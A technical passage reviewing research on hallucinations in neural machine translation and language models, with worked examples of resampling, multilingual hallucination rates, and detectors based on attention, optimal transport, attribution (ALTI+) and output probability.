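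In that experiment, nearly all the fluent detached outputs were word-for-word copies of training sentences. Those that occur naturally are harder to trace. Of the 44 different fully detached outputs the translators labeled, only 4 exactly matched a reference translation in the training data, so a search for exact copies would have missed the other 40. Many of those 40 contained long strings of words that were frequent in the training data. The wording of such outputs isn't suspicious in itself either, since "The staff were very friendly and helpful" correctly translates many real reviews.

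### Translating again with dropout

If a hallucination is an accident, a second attempt should often succeed. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units (30% in this model) at each training step. Developers normally disable dropout after training. If it stays on, each run uses a slightly different version of the network and may give a different translation.

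The researchers took 200 translations at random from those flagged for low probability and generated ten new versions of each. A quality-estimation model, which rates a translation without a reference, chose the best of the ten, and the researchers had people label the results. The number of correct translations rose from 66 (33%) to 170 (85%), so at least 104 of the 134 faulty translations were repaired. The share of hallucinations fell by two thirds. The sentence about mobile phones, first translated as a remark about friendly staff, now had a clumsy translation that followed the source, describing phones that can do "everything except on laundry and dustproofing".

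Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" in generation and not from a deep defect in the model. The result does show that the model could usually translate these sentences. It does not show that it usually would, because the procedure needed only one good translation out of ten and a second model to find it. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

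1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A model that failed on a sentence four times out of five could therefore still look repaired, although in ordinary use it gets only one attempt. If it failed that often on a whole class of sentences, the class would lie outside its competent regime, even though it was capable of translating them.

Resampling can distinguish bad luck from unfamiliar input only if it fails on unfamiliar text, and this experiment included only familiar text. Some out-of-domain hallucinations probably also depend on chance. Wang and Sennrich reduced their out-of-domain hallucination rate from 33% to 27% by narrowing the beam from 4 to 1, without changing the model.

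Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that these outputs are the most closely tied to repeated or nearly repeated training sentences, and so do reflect a defect. A detached output that persists after resampling may therefore come either from unfamiliar input or from a phrase that the model learned too well.

### Models that translate many languages

The German–English model had millions of examples for its only language pair. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) examined four models that translate between a hundred languages, many of which have far less training text. Three belong to the M2M-100 family, which was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. The fourth, SMaLL100, is a small model distilled from the largest M2M-100 model, using an equal number of training sentences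 for each language pair.

The models translated about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 64 directions, into and out of English. The researchers counted hallucinations automatically, treating an output as detached if the source had contributed unusually little to it. They set the threshold so that only 0.02% of translations fell below it on text the model handled well. They excluded outputs that scored very highly on other quality measures, and used a separate rule to catch repeated phrases.

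The table gives the average rate over the directions in each group. For low-resource directions, which involve a language with little training text, it also gives the median in brackets.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% (0.57%) | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.20% (2.86%) | 0.254% | 0.025% |
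| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% (1.42%) | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.22% (2.19%) | 0.034% | 0.000% |

The medians are much lower than the averages because a few directions have extremely high rates. In the directions with little or no training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, the medium M2M model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations. Detached outputs were more common in low-resource directions, while repetition was the main failure elsewhere.

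Changing the subject matter had little effect on hallucination rates. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues compared the Wikipedia results with medical text about COVID-19 in 18 translation directions. In low-resource directions, all four models hallucinated slightly less on the medical text, and in the other directions the rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. They suggest that few subjects are unfamiliar to models trained on billions of sentences from many domains. The effect that Wang and Sennrich found in a model trained only on medicine may therefore not carry over to models with such broad training.

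For these models, detached outputs are mainly a sign that a language had little training data. A model can be incompetent in such a language without a distribution shift, because the language was in its training data. Among the M2M models, low-resource directions with lower translation quality had more hallucinations, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.85.

SMaLL100 breaks this pattern, with a correlation of only −0.39. Its low hallucination rate did not mean better translations. From English to Welsh it scored 9.4 on a version of BLEU, compared with 26.5 for the largest M2M model. The researchers suspect that its shallow decoder, with 3 layers instead of 12, makes it depend more on the source. If so, a design choice can keep outputs attached to their input without making them correct, and an operator who monitored only detachment would overestimate SMaLL100's competence.

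More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic sentences appeared for different sources and from different models. The researchers found exact matches in the web text behind the training data. When one M2M model hallucinated, switching to another corrected repetitive outputs more often than detached ones, presumably because the models had all learned from the same text. NLLB, a translation model from outside the M2M family, worked much better as a replacement. If two models learned from the same data, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a strange output is right.

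### Prophecies from Google Translate

In July 2018, Kelleher reported in the *Fortune* article *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* that users of Google's translation service were getting religious text from meaningless input. They typed a word such as "dog" many times and set the input language to Hawaiian or another language with little training text. The Next Web's *Google Translate glitch predicts the second coming of Christ* (2018) quotes output for Maori that mentions the Doomsday Clock and signs that "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Repeating "ag" as Irish produced a sentence about the number of "the sons of Gershon", a family in the Old Testament.

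A Google spokesperson told Motherboard, the technology site that investigated the outputs, that this was "simply a function of inputting nonsense into the system". That explains why the output was wrong but not why it was religious. According to Motherboard's report, as excerpted on the blog Boing Boing, two experts thought Google might have trained the system on the Bible, which exists in many languages. Some translations from Somali also resembled verses in Exodus and Numbers. Neither expert is reported to have checked Google's training data, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

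The input in this case was far from anything in normal training text, and the bizarre output was a sign of that, but a simple check for repeated words would also have caught it. The reports also can't reliably show how often such outputs occur, because people shared the prophecies and had no reason to share translations that were merely nonsense.

### Large language models

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023. They could not count natural detached outputs because their method needs access to a model's internals, which OpenAI does not provide. Instead, they added spelling mistakes, stray words or wrong capitals to English sentences that the models had translated acceptably. Their first set of results covered only ChatGPT, which hallucinated in 0.18% of cases for mid-resource languages, 0.06% for low-resource ones and never for high-resource ones. Further sampling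 corrected almost all of the failures.

The language models also failed in different ways, writing in the wrong language, adding material or commenting on the task. Given a sentence about Luxembourg with a stray "it" at the front, a model replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated into Vietnamese. Like the apology prompted by a swear word, this reply has no support in the source but still depends on it.

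Later work with other language models found plenty of repetition, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had hardly ever produced. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* also compared which English sentences led to hallucinations in five target languages. Of the 2,178 sentences that did so in Chinese, only 5 to 19 also did so in each of the other languages. If unfamiliar English were the main cause, the same sentences should fail in several languages. Hallucinations are so rare that even this small overlap may exceed chance, but a monitor that examined only the English input would have had little basis for predicting them.

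Machine translation is still weakest in languages with little training text. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines words that openly available language models invent when they translate into Irish. An invented word may still be an attempt to translate something in the source, so these outputs are not necessarily detached. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence of detachment in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*. In May and June 2026, they tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on 2,100 sentences from the COVID-19 collection used in the 2023 medical comparison.

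Every system produced good English translations from widely spoken languages such as French, Hindi and Swahili. The language models often hallucinated when translating Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark about counting people's ten fingers and ten toes. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." A few outputs kept a single word from the input. For example, Gemini translated a Kanuri sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama as one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion.

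Many of these outputs had religious themes, as in 2018. Religious texts may again make up much of the available training material in these languages, but Bansal and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Four people also compared samples of the English translations with references and rated them from 1 to 5. The table shows how many received the lowest rating, which means a critical error. For Hindi and Dinka, all four people rated the same 42 sentences, so the table gives the range across raters. For the other two languages, they divided 168 sentences between them.

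| Source language | Microsoft | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0–2.4% | 0–2.4% |
| Lingala | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Dinka | Not supported | 38–60% |

These rates measure critical errors, which could include dangerous mistranslations that followed most of the source, so they are not hallucination rates. The raters also never saw the source sentences. Still, the gap between Hindi and Dinka is far larger than the disagreement between raters.

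Some models failed more visibly than others. Bansal and colleagues classed Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde as unsupported by Claude Haiku 4.5. They based this label on how often a model returned nothing, declined, repeated itself or used the wrong language. A user can notice most of those failures without knowing the source language, but the sentence about fingers and toes shows no such sign of failure.

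A test on a few reference translations would show an operator that a system is weak in Dinka, even without detached outputs. Differences between kinds of text within the language are harder to foresee. In the lowest-scoring languages, conversational medical sentences were translated especially badly, and in many cases all the output for that part of the collection was hallucinated. Bansal and colleagues give no counts by type of text, and the sentences may be hard for other reasons, such as their brevity. But the pattern suggests that subject matter and style can still affect detachment in current models when a language has little training text, even though medical text made no clear difference to the multilingual models in 2023.

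## Signals from attention

In translation models, the source reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, so when a translation has nothing to do with its source, the decoder may have attended to the source in an unusual way. Scores that measure how unusual the attention is detect fully detached outputs very reliably in some models, but do little better than chance in at least one widely used model.

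### Turning attention into a number

A decoder layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues average the heads of the last layer, which gives one weight Ωₜⱼ for each output step *t* and source token *j*. They then average over the *m* output steps:

πⱼ = (1/m) Σₜ Ωₜⱼ

The result is the source attention mass, the share of all attention that went to token *j* during the whole translation. The shares add up to 1. Suppose a source has five tokens, the last of which is the end-of-sentence marker that the system adds to every input, and that two different models each translate it with six tokens:

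| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked attention | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Even attention | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Several early studies associated the peaked pattern with a model that ignores its source, and Guerreiro and colleagues tested two scores designed to find it. Attn-to-EOS is simply the share of attention on the end marker, here 0.85 and 0.15. Attn-ign-SRC, which a team at Naver Labs Europe had used to filter training data, is the share of source tokens that the decoder has nearly ignored. It counts a token as ignored if its total attention over all output steps is below 0.2:

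Attn-ign-SRC = (1/n) × (number of source tokens with m·πⱼ < 0.2)

With six output tokens, the totals in the peaked case are 0.12, 0.18, 0.30, 0.30 and 5.10. Two of the five are below 0.2, so the score is 2/5, compared with 0 in the even case. The totals grow with the length of the output, so a twelve-token translation with the same peaked shares would also score 0.

### Why attention to the end marker is usually harmless

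On the annotated German–English corpus, almost all the translations that Attn-to-EOS flagged were correct, which contradicted the earlier belief that high attention to the EOS token indicates hallucination. Attn-ign-SRC was designed to catch the same pattern but did much better. Among the scores that need no reference translation, only Seq-Logprob, the model's average log-probability for its own output, detected more hallucinations.

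Attn-ign-SRC detects a wider range of patterns, including attention stuck on punctuation. It also flags translations, typically omissions, in which the decoder moved through the source in the normal order but skipped part of it.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, explain why a good translation can attend heavily to the end marker. An attention head passes on a weighted sum,

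zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ,

where αₜⱼ is the weight on source token *j* and vⱼ is its value vector, the information that the token supplies. In their German–English model, the value vector of the end marker had a length of almost zero. A weight of 0.85 on that token therefore adds almost nothing, and the decoder relies mainly on the text it has already written. When they trained the model five times from different random starting points, one of the five used the final full stop for this purpose instead.

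A translator needs little help from the source to write "gentlemen" after "ladies and", and the model also relied little on the source for predictable words. Across the test set, the model put more than half of its attention on the end marker or the full stop for 49% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 7% of numbers. Attention to the end marker is therefore normal when the model writes a predictable word. A fully detached output can consist entirely of words predicted in this way, but Attn-to-EOS doesn't measure how many of them should have depended on the source.

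The same thing happens in large language models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) covers tokens that attract a lot of attention but supply very little information. It cites work showing that these tokens have unusually small value vectors and that attention weights alone are a poor measure of a token's importance.

### Distance from normal attention

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues stopped looking for one particular pattern and measured how far a translation's attention is from normal. They used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. One can picture the attention mass as piles of sand on the source tokens. The Wasserstein distance between the piles π and a second arrangement r is the lowest possible cost of moving the sand,

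W(π, r) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ c(i, j),

where γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from token *i* to token *j* and c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit. The amounts must use up all of π and produce exactly r.

Their simplest score, Wass-to-Unif, compares the attention mass with a uniform distribution, in which every source token receives 1/n. Each move to a different token costs 1, however far apart the tokens are. The distance then has a simple formula:

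Wass-to-Unif = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

For the peaked example, this is ½ (0.18 + 0.17 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.65) = 0.65, because 0.65 of the mass has to move off the end marker. For the even example, it is ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The score would be the same if the peak were on another token.

Good translations do not have perfectly uniform attention either, so a second score, Wass-to-Data, compares a translation with real examples. The researchers first stored the attention masses of the 250,000 held-out translations that COMET, an automatic quality metric, had rated highest. For each new translation, the procedure is:

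1. Select stored examples whose translations are within 10% of the same length, up to a maximum of 1,000.
2. Compute the distance from the new attention mass to each of them, with a cost equal to the number of positions moved, c(i, j) = |i − j|.
3. Average the four smallest distances.

A translation is suspect if its attention is unlike even the most similar good examples. With this cost, the distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

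W₁(π, r) = Σₖ |(π₁ + … + πₖ) − (r₁ + … + rₖ)|

If the even example were one of the stored translations, its distance from the peaked example would be 0.23 + 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.88.

Wass-Combo combines Wass-to-Unif and Wass-to-Data. If a translation's Wass-to-Unif score is higher than that of 99.9% of the stored translations, the detector uses that score, rescaled to be comparable with Wass-to-Data. Otherwise it uses Wass-to-Data. None of this requires annotated hallucinations, although choosing the good examples depends on a quality metric.

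### Results by type of output

The corpus labels made it possible to test each score separately on the different types of hallucination. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

| Score | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-ign-SRC | 79.4 | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Wass-to-Data | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
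| Wass-Combo | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |

For all types combined, Seq-Logprob scored 83.4 and the best external detector scored 91.7. Scores differ more between types than between good detectors, and the differences between types are even clearer in the false alarm rates. To catch 90% of fully detached outputs, Wass-Combo has to flag 3.6% of other translations. This rises to 41% for oscillatory outputs and 65% for strongly detached ones, which is too high for practical use.

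Strongly detached outputs vary considerably in how much the source supports them. In one case, the source was the German name of the Greens/European Free Alliance group in the European Parliament, and the model wrote the name of a different group and added details about its members. The output evidently still reflected that the source named a parliamentary group. Some strongly detached outputs had Wass-Combo scores as high as those of fully detached outputs, while others had scores indistinguishable from those of ordinary translations.

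Most of the oscillatory outputs that the detector missed were mild, such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design." It may catch the severe ones partly because they are long. When a model gets stuck in a loop, it writes a long translation of a short source. Wass-to-Data compares it with other long translations, most of which had longer sources and so spread their attention over more tokens. When the comparison translations were not selected by length, AUROC over all types fell from 84.2 to 80.7. A simple comparison of source and output length might therefore catch some of the same cases.

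The detector also missed exact copies of the German source, which the translators had labelled as fully detached. The decoder had worked through the source token by token, so the attention looked normal. These misses are errors if the aim is to find bad translations, but not if the aim is to measure dependence on the input, because a copied sentence depends completely on the input. A program that compares the output with the source can find the copies.

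Wass-to-Data's AUROC fell by less than one point, to 83.3, when the researchers filled the store with translations of any quality instead of good ones. They take this as evidence that attention in hallucinations differs from attention in most other translations, including incorrect ones. If so, the score is useful for finding hallucinations but may miss a model that has left its competent regime and makes only ordinary errors.

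Two further tests, on other models and language pairs, had no hallucination labels, so Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three raters rated its quality 1 on a scale from 1 to 100. From Romanian to English, where almost all the 237 hallucinations were fully detached, Wass-to-Unif reached 99.3 and Wass-Combo 98.8. The Nepali-to-English test had only 30 hallucinations, nearly all oscillatory. Wass-Combo reached 90.2 on it, but Attn-ign-SRC scored 28.7, far worse than guessing. A looping output is often long, which raises the total attention on every source token, so the decoder may appear to have ignored none of them.

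The researchers also tried a fixed threshold that 1% of ordinary held-out translations exceed. Most fully detached outputs exceeded it. Such a threshold would flag about 13,000 of the 1.3 million held-out translations. Even if it flagged all 294 known hallucinations, they would make up only about 2% of the flagged translations.

### The same model, layer by layer

The 2023 scores use attention from only the last decoder layer and combine it across all output steps before measuring it. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) uses the same German–English corpus but measures attention in all six layers at every step.

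Their concentration score is also a distance from uniform attention, but it is not the same quantity as Wass-to-Unif. It charges for the number of positions moved, and it measures the distance separately at each step before taking the average. The difference matters for a good translation that follows its source word by word. Take a source of five tokens and a five-token translation that gives all its attention to a different source token at each step. Over the whole translation the attention is perfectly even. Compare it with two detached outputs that attend to one token throughout:

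| Attention | Wass-to-Unif (2023) | Average step distance (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A different token at each step | 0 | 1.6 |
| Always the last token | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Always the middle token | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The older score clearly separates the good translation from both detached ones. The newer score makes the output stuck on the middle token look less concentrated than the good translation. The study's values are much smaller than these, presumably because it scales the source length to 1.

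In the corpus, attention was more concentrated on average for hallucinated translations (0.296) than for the comparison group (0.249). The paper's method section treats low concentration as suspect, but all its reported results link hallucination to higher concentration. The comparison group, labeled confirmed-correct in the paper, contains 2,882 translations. The original annotation marked only 2,048 as correct, so at least 834 of the group probably contain lesser errors.

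Onyshchuk and colleagues also measured how far attention moves from one output step to the next. This movement averaged 0.082 in hallucinated translations and 0.124 in the comparison group. In a normal translation, attention shifts quickly during roughly the first quarter of the output and then settles into smaller movements. In hallucinated translations, attention was concentrated and static from the first step.

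At the first step the decoder has not produced any words, so an earlier wrong word cannot have caused the abnormal attention. This fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that exposure bias, the model's reliance on its own earlier words, leaves many bad starts unexplained. Onyshchuk and colleagues suggest that a detector could raise an alarm before the translation is complete, but they did not test one. A difference between group averages does not guarantee that the first few steps are enough to judge a single sentence.

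Their new score, routing consistency, measures whether the decoder keeps returning to the same place. For each layer, let pⱼ be the share of output steps at which source token *j* receives the most attention. The entropy of these shares,

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

is 0 if one token comes first at every step, and grows as more tokens take turns. Routing consistency is the average entropy over the layers with a minus sign in front. In the five-token example, an output stuck on one token scores 0, and the word-by-word translation scores −log 5, or −1.61. In the third layer, the comparison group averaged −1.77, while fully detached outputs were near 0 in every layer. A correct one-word translation could also score 0 if the model writes it as a single token, so very short outputs may need separate treatment.

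The table gives the AUROC of the three scores, combined over all layers. This version of Wass-to-Data compares average attention over the whole output, as in 2023.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration at each step | 93.7 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| Routing consistency | 95.7 | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| Wass-to-Data | 80.1 | 77.0 | 79.0 |

Routing consistency was the best of the three at detecting full detachment, but it was no better than guessing at detecting oscillation. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because the study allows several labels per translation and so counts 164 strongly detached outputs, compared with 90 in the original classification.

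The concentration score's performance varied greatly by layer. For fully detached outputs, it was almost useless in the first layer (AUROC 58.4), but its AUROC was above 93 in the second through fifth layers and 75.0 in the sixth. In the last layer, it was worse than guessing for the subtler types, with an AUROC of 46.1 for strongly detached outputs and 37.4 for oscillatory ones.

Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that the last layer focuses sharply on a few tokens whether or not the translation is good. A good translation would produce this result if it attended to one word at a time. Wass-to-Unif still reached 96.4 on fully detached outputs with the last layer alone, so the finding does not show that the 2023 detector used the wrong layer. Averaging attention over the output first smooths out the focus of a good translation, which moves from word to word, but keeps the fixed focus of a detached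 one.

### A model on which the scores fail

All the scores described so far depend on how a model normally distributes its attention, which varies between models. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators annotate outputs of NLLB-200, a multilingual model, in 18 translation directions. They then tested the optimal-transport scores on these outputs, using a store of about 600,000 reference translations for each direction. The average AUROC for detecting hallucinations was between 49 and 53, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

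A programming error is an unlikely explanation. On the older German–English corpus, Dale and colleagues reproduced the original result for Wass-to-Unif and came within two points of the original on the other two scores. The new test was harder in one respect, because detectors also had to rank hallucinations by severity, including those of only one or two words. But Seq-Logprob reached 79 on the same data, so the test was feasible for a signal from inside the model.

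In NLLB-200, about 75% of the weight in most attention heads goes to the end marker. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports an average of 83% for four African languages, with only 12% on tokens that carry content. If the end marker received 75% of the attention in the five-token example and the other tokens shared the rest equally, Wass-to-Unif would be 0.55, so a good translation from this model would look almost as abnormal as the peaked example.

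When Dale and colleagues removed the end marker and rescaled the other weights, Wass-to-Unif rose from 49 to 55 but Wass-to-Data and Wass-Combo fell slightly, so the end marker does not explain the whole failure. The same scores were much better at finding omissions, where Wass-to-Data and Wass-Combo both reached 71. This model's attention apparently contains some information about which parts of the source it has skipped, but hardly any about whether the output contains invented content.

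The problem also affects languages with plenty of training text. In *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024), the attention-based detector averaged 53 for high-resource pairs and 56 for low-resource ones. Its results for individual directions ranged from 36 (English to Arabic) to 65 (several other directions). Each direction has fewer than 200 annotated translations, so the individual figures are uncertain, but none is close to the results from 2023.

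### Does attention show what a model uses?

The failure on NLLB-200 illustrates a more general objection that researchers raised against attention well before anyone used it for these detectors. An attention weight measures how much of a token's vector enters a mixture, but not how much information that vector contains or whether later computation uses it.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as the change in the prediction when they removed a word, and found only a weak correlation. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They argued that if a model gives the same answer while attending to other words, the original weights are a doubtful explanation of that answer.

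Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed this in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Part of the dispute is whether an explanation has to be exclusive. Two sets of attention weights may lead to the same prediction by different routes, and the weights the model used could still describe the route it took.

The evidence from translation is mixed. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the attention of a German–English model with altered versions. The model still produced 68% of the function words, such as articles and prepositions, but only 21% of the content words. They conclude that attention alone cannot reliably explain the model's decisions. Their results also suggest that attention matters far more for names, nouns and verbs than for words predictable from the preceding text. This agrees with Ferrando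 and Costa-jussà, who defend attention as a guide to how translation models balance the source against the text already written, provided one knows which tokens supply almost no information.

An experiment by Dale and colleagues shows that the source's influence on a translation can fall without leaving a clear trace in the attention weights. They multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer in NLLB-200 by 0.3, which directly reduced the source's influence and made the translations worse. This scaling happens after a layer has computed its weights, so it can change them only indirectly, as the weaker signal affects later layers and later words. On these translations, the attention-based detector reached an AUROC of 61, while a method that estimates the source's contribution to each prediction reached 83. Dale and colleagues warn that such artificial hallucinations are a poor guide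 to natural ones.

However, a detector does not have to explain the model's output. It needs only a stable association between unusual attention and detached outputs, and for fully detached outputs this association is strong in the German–English and Romanian–English models. The objection to attention as explanation does not affect that result, but it limits what one can conclude from a single flag. A flag means that the attention was unusual for this model and that detachment is more likely, but it does not measure how much the source influenced the output.

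The association between attention and detachment may not hold in a new model, so an operator would have to check it on outputs from that model that people have labelled as detached. Without this check, an absence of alarms could mean either that the outputs depend on their input or that detachment does not show in the model's attention, as is the case with NLLB-200.

The German–English tests used only familiar text, so they provide no direct evidence about distribution shift. Unfamiliar text might change the attention even in translations that remain attached to their source, for instance because the sentences are longer or arranged differently. Wass-to-Data would be the most vulnerable to this, since it compares each translation with stored examples of familiar text. Flagging these translations would be an error for someone looking for hallucinations, but it could be useful to someone looking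 for shift.

Attention is also often unavailable. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, could not use it to check the output of large language models because they did not have the models' weights when evaluating translations. They instead used a separate word-alignment model and flagged runs of two or three output words with no counterpart in the source. Huang and colleagues also apply optimal transport to word alignment, and leave a word unmatched if nothing in the other sentence is close enough in meaning. Their method averaged 79 on the 18 directions of the NLLB-200 test, compared with 53 for the attention-based detector. However, their method compares the content of the two sentences, so it detects unsupported content whether or not the model used its input.

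## Signals from attribution and probability

Attribution methods estimate how much each token contributes to a prediction, which attention weights do not show. In translation, they directly estimate how much the source contributes relative to the text already written. The model's probability for its own output is a signal that takes less computation, since a translation system already calculates it.

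### Tracing a prediction back to the source

Voita and colleagues used layerwise relevance propagation, a method from image recognition. It gives the predicted token a credit of 1 and works back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that unit *j* has credit Rⱼ and that unit *i* in the layer below adds zᵢⱼ to its input. Leaving out a constant term, unit *i* then receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺,

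where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as 0. If three units add 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a credit of 0.8, they receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The total does not change from layer to layer. In a translation model, some of the credit passes through cross-attention to the encoder and ends up on source tokens. The rest ends up on tokens already written.

In their English–French models, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. The share was higher overall in models trained on more data. The same share can therefore be normal for one model or position and low for another, so an operator could not copy a threshold from a different system.

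Voita and colleagues also used the method to directly test Wang and Sennrich's explanation that ordinary training makes a model rely too much on its own earlier words. They gave several models random openings to continue. The source kept more influence in a model with minimum risk training than in an ordinary one. Replacing 10% of the output-side words with random ones during training also raised the source's share of influence, while doing the same to source words lowered it. These results support the explanation, but they don't show whether a low source share identifies natural hallucinations.

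### ALTI+ step by step

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* introduced ALTI+, which needs less computation. It uses the fact that the output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one for each input. In cross-attention, there is one vector for each source token and one for the text already written, which bypasses the attention through a residual connection. The method has four steps:

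1. Split the block's output vector y into these vectors, Tⱼ.
2. Measure how close each one is to y. The closeness is max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖), where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values in a vector. Divide each closeness by the total, so that the contributions add up to 1.
3. Combine the layers. The text's vector already contains information from the source, which earlier layers added, so part of its contribution goes to the source.
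4. Add up the contributions of all source tokens.

In this invented example, two source tokens, A and B, and one token already written, W, contribute to an output vector of (4, 2). The absolute values of its entries add up to 6.

| Token | Vector | Distance from (4, 2) | Closeness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| B | (0, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| W | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

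The source's share after this layer is 0.71. Suppose the next layer takes 0.30 directly from the source and 0.70 from the text's vector. Since 0.71 of that vector comes from the source, the source's share becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.80. The encoder also mixes the source tokens with each other. ALTI+ traces this mixing, which changes how the credit is divided between source tokens but not their total.

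Dale and colleagues scored a whole translation by averaging the source's share over all output tokens, and they call this score ALTI. For example, three output tokens with shares of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55 give a score of 0.67.

Unlike an attention score, ALTI+ gives almost no credit to a token that has a large attention weight but a vector close to zero, such as the end marker. Its cross-attention contributions matched human word alignments better than raw attention weights did, with an error rate of 38.8% against 47.7%. But ALTI+ leaves out the final softmax, so it measures what went into the last layer's vector, not why the model chose one word over another.

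Neither attribution method captures all of the source's influence. If a model writes "York" after "New", they may give most of the credit to "New", even though the model wrote "New" because the source named the city. A low share of credit for the source is therefore normal for a single word, but suspicious if it persists through the whole output.

### Why the average works best for total detachment

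In 2022, Dale and colleagues tested the score on the annotated German–English corpus. The table compares it with Seq-Logprob and with three detectors that use another model. Precision is measured at 90% recall.

| Detector | AUROC, all types | Precision, all types | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| Seq-Logprob | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
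| XNLI | 90.9 | 24.1% | 98.7 | 60.4% |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |

The corpus contains about 120 fully detached outputs. To catch 108 of them, ALTI would flag about 160 translations, 52 of them wrongly. Seq-Logprob would flag about 350, roughly 240 of them wrongly. For all types of hallucination together, neither method is much use at this level of recall. Dale and colleagues count 9.5% of the corpus as hallucinations, so flagging translations at random would have a precision of 9.5%.

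Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging explains the contrast. In a 20-token output, for example, a normal token might have a source share of 0.60 and a detached one 0.20. The average would be 0.20 if all 20 tokens were detached but 0.50 if only five were, and a good translation with many predictable words could also score 0.50. The scores of strongly detached outputs formed two clusters, one near the fully detached outputs and one near ordinary errors. They did not establish whether the proportion of detached tokens separates the clusters.

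Scoring each word separately avoids this dilution. In their later work on NLLB-200, the multilingual model on which the attention scores failed, Dale and colleagues also tried to detect individual words with no basis in the source. ALTI+ contributions identified these words better than the model's probabilities did, though Seq-Logprob was the better detector for whole sentences. The two word-level measures make different errors. Probability tends to be low at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, while the source's share tends to be low at the end of a word, which the earlier letters largely determine. Combining the two measures improved the results.

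### Where in the source the credit goes

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found that the source's overall share can be misleading. They altered 50,000 English sentences by deleting letters, capitalising words or inserting a token at the start. They kept the cases where an English–Chinese model translated the original acceptably but produced something almost entirely different for the altered version, which gave them 2,200 pairs of a good and a hallucinated translation of nearly the same sentence.

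They then used relevance propagation to compare the two halves of each pair. The source's share of the credit was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, though it should have been lower if hallucinations came from neglect of the source. Two other patterns distinguished the hallucinations much better. Their credit was concentrated on a few source tokens, often near the beginning of the sentence, and it stayed on the same tokens from one output word to the next.

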